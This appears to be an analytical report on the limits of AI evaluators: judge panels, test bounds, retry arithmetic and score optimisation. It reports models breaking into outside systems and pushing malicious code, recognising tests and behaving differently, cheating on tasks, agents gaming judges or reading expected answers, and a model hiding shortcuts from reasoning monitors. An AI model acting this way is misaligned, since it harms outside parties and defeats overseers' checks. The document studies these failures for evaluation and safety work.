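How useful a panel looks depends on what it is compared with. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards models from its members' own families. Kohli compares a panel with its own best member, which is a much harder standard. Kohli's panel also does well against the easier standard of its members' average, scoring 72.0% on MNLI while the nine judges averaged 67.5%.

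It is sometimes right to compare a panel with its average judge rather than its best one, because a team can identify its best judge only by testing the candidates on labelled examples. Without labels, a panel protects the team from relying on a single, unusually bad judge, even if it adds little to a good one.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong result for combining weak evaluators. A language model wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. A method called Weaver chose one answer to each question using 33 verifiers, a mixture of judge models and models trained to score answers. It estimated each verifier's accuracy mostly from patterns of agreement, with correct labels for 1% of the data, and gave more accurate verifiers more weight. The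 chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average. Choosing by a plain average of ten highly ranked scoring models gave 69.1%, barely better than the 68.4% from taking the first answer.

Weighting had more potential to help Weaver than Kohli's panel because Weaver's verifiers differed more in quality. Their success rates differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points, whereas the accuracy of Kohli's judges on MNLI differed by about 7 points. Weaver's task was also easier in one respect, because it only had to rank one correct answer first in a list that often contained many correct answers, whereas a code reviewer usually has a single patch to accept or reject. Even so, the gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers, and they attribute this to biases the verifiers share on hard examples.

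Choosing panel members for variety can also help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and made more varied errors. They replaced judges among the six most accurate with judges ranked 15th or lower. But they chose and scored the panels on the same labelled items, so gains on new work will probably be smaller.

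### From language tasks to code review

We can't assume that the figure of about two votes applies directly to code review. Kohli warns that correlation may differ there, because the judges in all four datasets choose from a few fixed labels. A code reviewer can point to many separate problems and may be able to run the program. When a gate requires every judge to approve, its reliability depends on how often they all miss the same fault, which the effective number of votes does not directly measure.

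Other evidence suggests that the problem itself does carry over. The experiment by Ron and colleagues involved working code, though it measured mistakes in the programs, not mistakes by reviewers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) covers grading against written criteria, which is closer to how teams grade agents. It compares language models with a different type of judge, a decision model called Jev. On 82 of the 83 items that Jev got confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. No panel using the median verdict clearly beat the best single judge on any of the seven sets of gradings.

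In code review, a judge may also share errors with the model that wrote the code. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, since a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A team that has Codex agents review Codex's code, as Lopopolo's did, may face the same bias.

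A team could measure how often its judges miss the same faults by testing them all on the same samples of its own code, where the faults are already known. Kohli's estimate settled after 200 to 300 labelled items, but a sample of code would need to include many faulty changes.

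## What passing every evaluation does not show

Even if a team's evaluators never misjudged a piece of work, passing every evaluation would not prove that a system works, because evaluators judge only the cases someone gives them. This limit applies even when nobody is trying to raise the score.

### Necessary and sufficient checks

A check is necessary if all sound work passes it, and sufficient if only sound work passes it. Failing a necessary check proves there is a fault, but passing it proves there is none only if the check is also sufficient. Refusing an empty password is necessary for a safe login routine but not sufficient, since the patch that accepts a single space does that too. A test for a single space would catch that patch, but a routine that accepts two spaces would pass both tests. Adding tests one at a time gives a sufficient set only if together they cover every wrong password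 someone could type.

A failure is therefore usually stronger evidence than a pass. Accepting one wrong password disproves the claim that the routine is safe, but rejecting a thousand does not prove it. A failure is also stronger evidence when evaluators are fallible, as long as they rarely reject sound work. The evaluator in the earlier example fails 5% of sound changes and 63% of faulty ones, so a failure divides the odds that a change is sound by 12.6, whereas a pass multiplies them by only 2.6. If 80% of changes are sound, a failure lowers the probability that a given change is sound to 24%.

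With a harsh evaluator, by contrast, a pass shifts the odds more than a failure does. If the evaluator passes only 70% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a change is sound by 7, while a failure divides them by only 3.

### Three hundred clean cases

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of all the situations it will meet, and a team tests it on n cases drawn at random from those situations. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

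(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n test cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 passes, the bound is 1%, and a system with a 1% failure rate would still pass all 300 cases about 5% of the time. At 100,000 requests a day, that rate means 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 passes with no failures, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

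The formula assumes that the evaluator detects every failure in the cases it covers. The bound is higher for weaker evaluators, and adding more of them lowers it up to a point. The table assumes that none of the evaluators from the earlier example reports a failure. They share a blind spot containing 10% of all failures, and each misses 30% of the rest.

| Evaluators | Cases | Upper bound on the failure rate |
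|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 11 | 300 | 1.1% |
| 1 that never errs | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3,300 | 0.14% |

Adding ten more evaluators makes it less likely that a failure among the 300 outputs went unnoticed. But no number of evaluators can bring the bound below 1%, because none of them can detect a failure on an input that nobody tried. One mediocre evaluator grading 3,300 cases does as much grading as eleven evaluators grading the same 300, and gives a bound almost eight times lower. Adding cases usually takes more work than adding evaluators, though, since someone has to find realistic tasks and the system has to attempt each of them.

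### Whether the cases resemble real use

The 3/n bound holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of real use. Testers would learn little about the rest of an application from three hundred variations on one login fault. A random sample is also poor evidence about users who search for failures on purpose. Gal points out that a malicious user can put unlimited effort into improving a prompt, so testers can estimate or bound the risk but never know it.

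Some failures occur almost entirely in one unusual kind of situation. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it.

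Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. When Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, it found no other cases as serious. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, all in exercises that one outside partner had built, and a very large sample of other work could easily have contained none of them. Anthropic has since added an exercise of this kind to its tests and thinks other gaps probably remain.

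A company with existing users can check how well its test cases match real use. OpenAI had five recent models write new final replies to about 100,000 older public conversations, graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and compared the rates with its estimates for current use. It did this because people now use AI differently, so older conversations may not bring out the same failures.

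### Whether the system behaves the same when tested

The bound also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Gal gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars switched to a low-pollution mode during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen designed its cars to do this, and somebody would have to program a login routine to do something similar, but language models can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

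In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that signs that models recognised they were being evaluated rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Suppressing this recognition increased covert harmful behaviour and inducing it reduced that behaviour, which suggests that recognition was affecting the results.

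The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) announced its inquiry in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives the results of running eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see whether the behaviour would recur. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Two later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%.

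The later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that the exercise was an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model acts as people intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the large apparent improvement meant that the later models behaved better or that they were better at recognising the test.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. Investigating its own four incidents, it found that adding more alignment exercises to training made models less prone to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. But it measured this with another evaluation, so the result does not rule out that the models recognized they were being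 tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that asking a model about its conduct can be a poor test of what it will do. They replayed the July incident with simulated tools, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. It still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. This model could have scored well on an evaluation made up of questions about right and wrong.

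Recognizing a test can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and a correct description moved them in the opposite direction from a wrong one.

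In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. The results fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line revealed both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

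If a model recognises all 300 cases as tests and passes them all, the result puts an upper limit on its failure rate only in cases it recognises as tests. Adding evaluators or more cases of the same kind cannot show how far that rate differs from the failure rate in real use. Measuring the difference requires data from real use, which Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track.

### Proofs that cover every input

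Formal verification avoids the sampling problem. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a person or a model writes a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A program called a proof assistant checks every step. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes proof assistants such as Lean as the most trustworthy formal tools and notes that engineers have used them to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems.

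A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For the login routine, the specification might be that it grants access only if the submitted password matches the stored one. A valid proof of this would show that the routine rejects an empty field, a single space and every other wrong password. The 3/n bound would not apply, and it would not matter whether the code could detect a test.

Cost has kept formal verification rare. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, says that verified code is still too expensive for most commercial software, though language models can speed up the work. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports that an automated workflow produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

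A proof establishes only the property in the specification. A proof that a program never crashes with a memory error does not show that it computes the right answers. If the specification for the login routine required it only to refuse an empty field, there could be a valid proof that the patch that accepts a single space meets the specification. This is the risk in Littlewood and Wright's model of safety cases, where any system passes verification if the specification is wrong. A specification also leaves out qualities that nobody thought to state, and some requirements, such as a considerate reply to a frustrated customer, are hard to state precisely.

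The definitions and assumptions that a proof assistant accepts without proof can be wrong too. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake of this kind that made one theorem weaker than the claim in the company's paper, though Claude had also proved the stronger version. Succinct says it found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the work easier for people to review. The project also uncovered a real bug and took only one to two times as long as writing the paper.

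### Whether to release on the strength of evaluations

Nobody can write a full specification for a general-purpose agent, so companies must decide whether to release one on incomplete evidence. Those who base the decision on evaluations argue that the alternatives are worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) states that "we cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it". OpenAI combines fixed evaluations with monitoring and with auditors who search for bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each method has limits. Failures found in testing are useful even if passing every test proves little. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even when the model has said the situation is simulated.

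Mckernon (2023), in *Improving the safety of AI evals*, warns that people may trust a certified system too much and take fewer precautions with it than with an uncertified one, so certification could reduce safety overall. Companies that sell AI also have a reason to prefer quick, lax tests that reassure customers. And a test that stops flawed but honest systems while letting deceptive ones through leaves a higher share of deceptive systems among those that pass. Mckernon would keep using evaluations but prefers a few that filter well, and advises "Don't throw every eval at every model".

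The two positions differ mainly over what people do after a system passes. Mckernon offers no data on whether certification makes people careless, and thought in 2023 that most people knew how weak the evaluations were. The danger would grow if people's confidence in evaluations grew faster than the evaluations improved. A team can limit the danger by keeping precautions that do not depend on the result, such as isolated test environments, live monitoring and audits of accepted work. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

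Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that its environment was simulated.

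## What changes when a score decides something

An evaluator's error rate depends on the work it grades. The 37% false-pass rate in the earlier example applies to faulty changes that an agent wrote and submitted once. If the agent keeps revising a change until it passes, or a team picks whichever version scores best, the same evaluator can pass far more faulty work.

### Observing and deciding

If an evaluator's score has no effect on the work, the evaluator is only observing. Suppose a team runs a judge model over last month's merged patches and plots the average score, but never acts on it. If the judge overrates patches with long comments, the chart will be too favourable, but the patches will be unaffected.

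An evaluator has consequences when someone uses its score to reward or block something. If a team uses the same judge to decide which patches to merge, patches with long comments get merged more often. If the team also chooses the agent's instructions by the judge's score, it will tend to choose instructions that produce long comments. The average score then rises from month to month, partly because of the long comments.

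The judge in this example can be exploited through its own errors, even though nobody is trying to fool it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar drift in agents that modify themselves over many generations. Evaluation favours variants that look safe when tested, so the gap between tested and real behaviour widens "without any explicit adversary".

### Where the pressure comes from

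Training usually optimises most strongly for the score. It adjusts a model after each batch of scored answers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the change carries over to every later task. Automatic prompt rewriting searches over the model's instructions and leaves the model unchanged. A program has a language model rewrite the instructions, reruns the evaluation and keeps the new version if the score rises. An agent that retries until its tests pass also searches, but only over versions of one piece of work.

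People apply pressure to a score when they use it to choose among versions, often without noticing. Suppose a team compares 20 versions of a prompt on 100 test cases, and every version would pass 70% of cases in the long run. If the versions pass or fail each case independently, the highest score will average about 78%. The team adopts the version with that score and reports an eight-point improvement, even though it is no better than the others.

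The damage from the search depends on the number of tries and on how much the agent learns from each. It learns little from a bare "rejected", but a list of failed checks lets it work out where to make the next edit, even if that edit only gets past the check without repairing the fault.

### Three routes to a higher score

The simplest way for faulty work to pass evaluation is by luck. Every fallible evaluator passes some faulty work, so an agent that submits enough versions will eventually submit a faulty one that passes, even if it knows nothing about the evaluator.

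Work can also score higher by matching the grader's preferences. A judge model may give higher scores for a confident tone, a certain layout or particular technical terms, and a search will pick these up if they are easier to produce than better work. Unlike a lucky pass, this advantage carries over to other tasks, because a prompt that has picked up the terms a judge rewards will raise the score on every case that judge grades.

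The remaining route is to interfere with something the grader depends on, such as the test files, the stored answers or the software that reads the judge's verdict. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, separates this from gaming the judge because the agent changes the conditions of the evaluation. In the login task, an agent with permission to edit the tests could weaken a test and leave the login routine unchanged.

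Adding an evaluator affects each route differently. It makes lucky passes rarer if its errors are independent of the other evaluators' errors. It does little against catering if the new evaluator rewards the same qualities as the old one, and the evidence on shared errors suggests it probably will. It can also make interference easier, because each new evaluator adds files, labels and software that somebody has to protect.

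### The arithmetic of retries

If five checks each pass faulty work 30% of the time, independently of one another, a faulty change passes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.243%. Independence is a generous assumption, because it means the checks share no blind spots. Even so, an agent that submits a new faulty version each time, and learns nothing from the rejections, needs about 412 attempts on average to get one through.

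If the agent learns which check failed and can revise the relevant part without disturbing the others, it needs 1/0.3, or about 3.3, tries on average to pass one check. Passing five in turn takes about 17 tries, or fewer if the first version already passes some of them.

| Checks | Average tries, blind | Average tries, one check at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 412 | 17 |
| 10 | 169,000 | 33 |
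| 20 | 29 billion | 67 |

Each added check more than triples the number of tries a blind search needs, but it adds only about three tries to a search with detailed feedback. A team that goes from five checks to ten therefore gets much less protection than multiplying the error rates suggests. In practice, an edit that fixes one failure often causes another, so the true figure will usually lie between the two columns.

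Suppose the agent gets 20 tries and its edits never repair the underlying fault. A blind search gets faulty work past all five checks 4.7% of the time, and a guided search does so 76% of the time. If sound work also passes within 20 tries, a pass after a guided search multiplies the odds of soundness by only 1/0.76, or 1.3. This raises the probability that a change is sound from the earlier figure of 80% to 84%. A team that multiplies the weights of five single-attempt passes, each 0.95/0.3, would calculate 99.9%.

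The assumption that no edit repairs anything is extreme, since agents often do repair the fault that a check detects. But the calculation shows why the number of passed checks can't be interpreted without knowing how the work passed them.

The 30% rate may be too low. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) measured a false-acceptance rate of about 71% when a small model, Mistral-7B, served as the verifier in a check-and-repair loop. Five independent checks that weak would let a faulty version through after five or six blind attempts, on average.

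When a check fails, some pipelines rerun it without changing the work. This is reasonable when a test failed because a server was down. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a pipeline which reruns checks until they pass, and keeps no record of the attempts, accumulates accepted work that passed by luck. It recommends recording how many runs each pass took.

### Why wrong acceptances gather on hard tasks

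The share of accepted work that is sound also depends on how often the agent produces sound work. Suppose sound work passes each of the five checks 95% of the time, and so passes all five 77% of the time. Suppose also that 5% of the agent's attempts at a task are sound. Out of 100,000 blind attempts, 5,000 would be sound and 3,869 of those would pass, along with 231 of the 95,000 faulty ones. About 94% of the accepted versions would be sound.

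If only 0.1% of attempts at a harder task are sound, the same checks with the same error rates would pass 77 sound attempts and 243 faulty ones out of 100,000. Only 24% of what the gate accepts would then be sound.

If the agent is allowed only a few attempts, it gives up on most hard tasks, so the problem stays small. The next table shows what would happen if the agent attempted 100 easier tasks and 100 harder ones, and submitted the first version of each that passed.

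| Attempts allowed per task | Sound work accepted | Faulty work accepted | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 89% |
| 10 | 33 | 4 | 88% |
| 100 | 100 | 26 | 79% |
| No limit | 119 | 81 | 59% |

More retries complete more tasks correctly, but from 100 attempts onwards, most of the additional results accepted are faulty. The team sees every task finished and every check passed, even though the share of sound work has fallen by 30 percentage points.

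Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the formula behind these figures. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both sound and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The probability of ending up with accepted, sound work after N attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor approaches 1 as attempts accumulate, so the probability rises towards a limit of a / s. For the harder task, that limit is 24%. More attempts never reduce the chance of a correct result on any one task, but the overall share of sound work falls because the extra attempts bring in more of the tasks with low limits.

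Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in practice. They had language models write 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, and submitted the first that passed its ordinary tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check whether that solution was correct. The share of submitted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though each attempt was independent of the ones before it. The models solved easy problems within a few tries, so the later attempts went to the hard ones, where a solution that passed was more likely to be wrong.

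They then asked how many attempts a team should allow if accepting a wrong solution does more harm than accepting a right one does good. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if attempts were free. In the example above, the same ratio gives a net gain of 16 with a limit of ten attempts and a net loss of 6 with a limit of 100. The study's exact limits will not carry over to current agents, since the models were from 2024 or earlier and the problems were short. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, which the researchers could not explain. A subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the gap between passing and being correct, so better tests would have helped considerably.

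A false-pass rate measured on one model's work may not hold for another's. Iyengar found that HumanEval's ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs made up a larger share of what weak models got past the tests. The two results are compatible because weak models write many more wrong programs. A team that upgrades its agent and keeps its tests will have fewer faulty changes to catch, but may catch a smaller fraction of them.

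Asking more judges does not reliably raise the success rate. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge model with the majority verdict of nine such calls. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, nine calls raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, from 50.7% to 53.4%. The final success rate barely moved. A third of all the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight available judges, and when most judges share an error, a majority vote makes that error more likely. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls raised success by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidate answers to choose from, because the majority accepted fewer wrong answers than a single judge did.

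### Failures in a prompt-rewriting loop

The retry arithmetic covers only luck. The most detailed account of production failures from catering and interference is *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on automatic prompt rewriting for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality assessment. Wahi argues that such a loop steers prompts towards the evaluator's errors instead of averaging those errors out.

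In an early prototype, the loop was supposed to improve a judge model that rated code from 1 to 5. A language-model optimiser kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text without ratings, and the evaluation software filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the typical human rating than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The selection gate promoted the version without a rubric, and only a human audit caught the failure.

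A judge that rates everything 3 has an evidential weight of 1, but it won because the loop measured closeness to the human scores rather than the ability to tell good work from bad. Wahi observes that every component behaved as specified. The default rating was meant to handle errors, and nobody had thought of it as part of the metric.

Another loop optimised an agent's prompt using a judge that compared the agent's explanation of a contract problem with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain terms, so the optimiser changed the prompt to make the agent use them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying problems did not change.

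That case also shows how a gamed evaluator can distort a combined result. Wahi's compliance suites scored each case separately on the verdict, the passage quoted and the reasoning. If a team averaged three such scores, the jump in the reasoning score alone would raise the average by 19 points. If the team instead required each case to pass all three checks, some cases would newly pass even though the analysis was no better.

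A wrong label did more lasting harm. A bug in the software that imported human reviews had marked an agreement as compliant, although it lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but removed one of the agent's skills. If the evaluation had been used only for monitoring, the bug would have produced just one wrong number.

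The largest gap between score and ability arose when agents had access to the expected answers. On a suite of 47 contract cases, agents scored 100% in early runs with that access, and the same agent scored 68.1% without it. Across six suites, every compromised run scored 100%, while the clean results ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. The perfect scores revealed the problem because one of the 47 cases had a faulty expected answer that no honest analysis would produce, and the agents had passed it.

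Tuning on too few cases made the loop's results misleading, even though the labels and software had no faults. Wahi's team adjusted a code-quality judge on 15 code directories until it matched the human score on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it matched the reference score on only 51.9%.

Adding a second judge did not solve the problem. In the later version of the system, a judge model reviewed each proposed change to a prompt before the software applied it. It approved six changes that lowered the measured pass rate, which in one suite fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. The optimiser could revise a rejected change up to three times, and it stored the judge's objections. Wahi admits that a change accepted on the third try may just be better at satisfying the judge. His main remedy is to let fixed rules overrule the judge.

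The report has one author and draws on internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. Most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one family. For 39 of the 54 code directories, a model calibrated on human scores supplied the reference score. The improvement from 0.96 to 0.92 is too small to be meaningful as a measurement, but it decided which version won. The changes in the phrasing and contract cases are much larger than the one case by which repeated runs typically differed, so the failures do happen, but the report doesn't establish how often. Wahi collected them while doing other work, and in the largest optimisation run none of the system's safeguards was triggered.

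### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to check whether the model is taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty turned the reasoning from a source of information about the model into something that training could improve.

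Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61% during training. Over the same period, the features of solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

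A rough calculation shows what someone relying on the reasoning would see. Suppose the solution features track the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end there would be 126, of which it mentioned 80 and left out 46. A monitor that counted admitted shortcuts would report a fall of about 10%, although the total had risen by about a quarter and the unmentioned ones had quadrupled. A monitor that counted the terms would report a much larger improvement.

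Google has good evidence that the penalty reduced mentions of shortcuts. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. The comparison is needed because mentions might have fallen somewhat even without a penalty on the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that training on a flawed score can make reasoning less revealing, and its monitor flagged only 18% of the runs in which models exploited the flaw. Google's evidence is limited to one small run, which was not part of any production model, and one comparison.

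Earlier research had produced the same effect on purpose. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfied a monitor could lead it to hide its reward hacking. The paper adds that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can end with the same near-zero monitor score even though one model rarely cheats and another almost always does, so a team can't tell from the score alone which model it has.

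Dragan and Popa use the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a penalty would reduce the shortcuts that the monitor can see, but it would also make the monitor less informative.

### The case for letting tests decide

One objection is that tests are useful because their results have consequences. In the login task, the agent fixes the routine because the empty-password test blocks the merge. A team that only plotted the result on a chart would ship the fault.

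Good experimental evidence supports this. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared the same coding agent with and without a verifier that checked its claims as it worked and sent back refutations and counterexamples. Each benchmark's own scoring, separate from the verifier, determined whether the agent had solved a task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved only with the verifier | Solved only without it |
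|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 87 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (security) | 50 | 11 | 3 |

The verifier's verdicts had consequences, and the work improved on a measure that the agent was not responding to. The kind of feedback probably mattered. A counterexample shows the agent the fault itself, and fixing it is often the easiest response, whereas a bare score mainly shows which versions the grader rates highly.

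Strict evaluators also let fewer faulty results pass by luck. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested evaluation suites that agents had designed for themselves in four settings, including airline and retail customer service. The suites passed 6% to 64% of tasks, although the agent had succeeded on 66% to 90%. Each setting had at most ten false passes, compared with dozens to hundreds of false failures. Retrying until such a suite gives a pass wastes many attempts but lets few faulty results through.

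Wasted retries can do harm of their own if the agent damages sound work while responding to a false alarm. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when checking and fixing pays off. Let p be the chance that a step is correct before checking. The check catches a share c of the errors and the agent repairs a share r of those. The check also raises a false alarm on a share f of the correct steps, and the agent breaks a share b of those while "correcting" them. The loop improves reliability only if

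(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

Suppose 95% of steps are correct, c and r are both 80%, and f is 10%. If the agent breaks a fifth of the correct steps it revises, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 60% to 69%. If it breaks half of them, the chance falls to 51%. When most steps are already correct, there are many more chances to break a correct step after a false alarm than to fix a wrong one after a true alarm.

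The condition doesn't account for confidence, because r counts only real repairs. When an agent edits a faulty step so that the check passes but the fault remains, the step is no less reliable than before, but the team now sees a passed check instead of a warning.

Newer models may do this less often when it would mean cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, had warned that cheating on agent benchmarks could become a larger threat if more capable models also got better at finding new ways to cheat. But an honest agent can still pass by luck. After reading "the routine accepts an empty password", it may add a rule against empty passwords and submit the patch that still accepts a single space.

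## How measured qualities draw effort away from unmeasured ones

An evaluator whose verdicts are all correct can still make work worse, even if the agent neither cheats nor gets lucky. This happens when the agent shifts effort towards what the evaluator measures and away from something else that matters, such as whether the login page works with a screen reader. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this under-investment as a kind of reward hacking, distinct from exploiting tests or tampering with the evaluation software.

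### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage here means the share of important qualities that some evaluator measures, not the share of code that tests run. Accuracy is how often an evaluator is right about the quality it measures. A set of evaluators can have perfect accuracy and low coverage.

*Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark for the maintainability of AI-written code, includes a task in which an agent extends an addition function to more and more types of number. The agent can write one general function for all the types or a separate copy for each. Both versions add correctly, so both rightly pass every test. But the separate copies are harder to extend later, and more tests of addition would not reveal that, so the benchmark also checks the structure of the code.

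More accurate scoring can't make up for qualities a rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even with a strong verifier, training can teach a model to satisfy an incomplete rubric while the overall quality of its answers falls.

Researchers also leave many qualities unmeasured. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making AI-written code more readable, faster or more secure. Only 70 measured any such quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve, so most could not have shown whether another got worse.

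### Workers with several tasks

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, but critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the tested skills.

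In the model, two tasks are substitutes if working on one makes the other harder. A bonus for test scores then draws attention away from what the tests don't measure, and the employer can encourage the unmeasured task only by reducing the bonus for the measured one. If working on one task makes the other easier, the tasks are complements, and a bonus for one encourages effort on both.

A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing without some of that unmeasured care, the best contract of the kind they study is a fixed wage, with no bonus for finishing on time. They assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a fixed wage is a score that the team records but never uses to accept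 or reject work.

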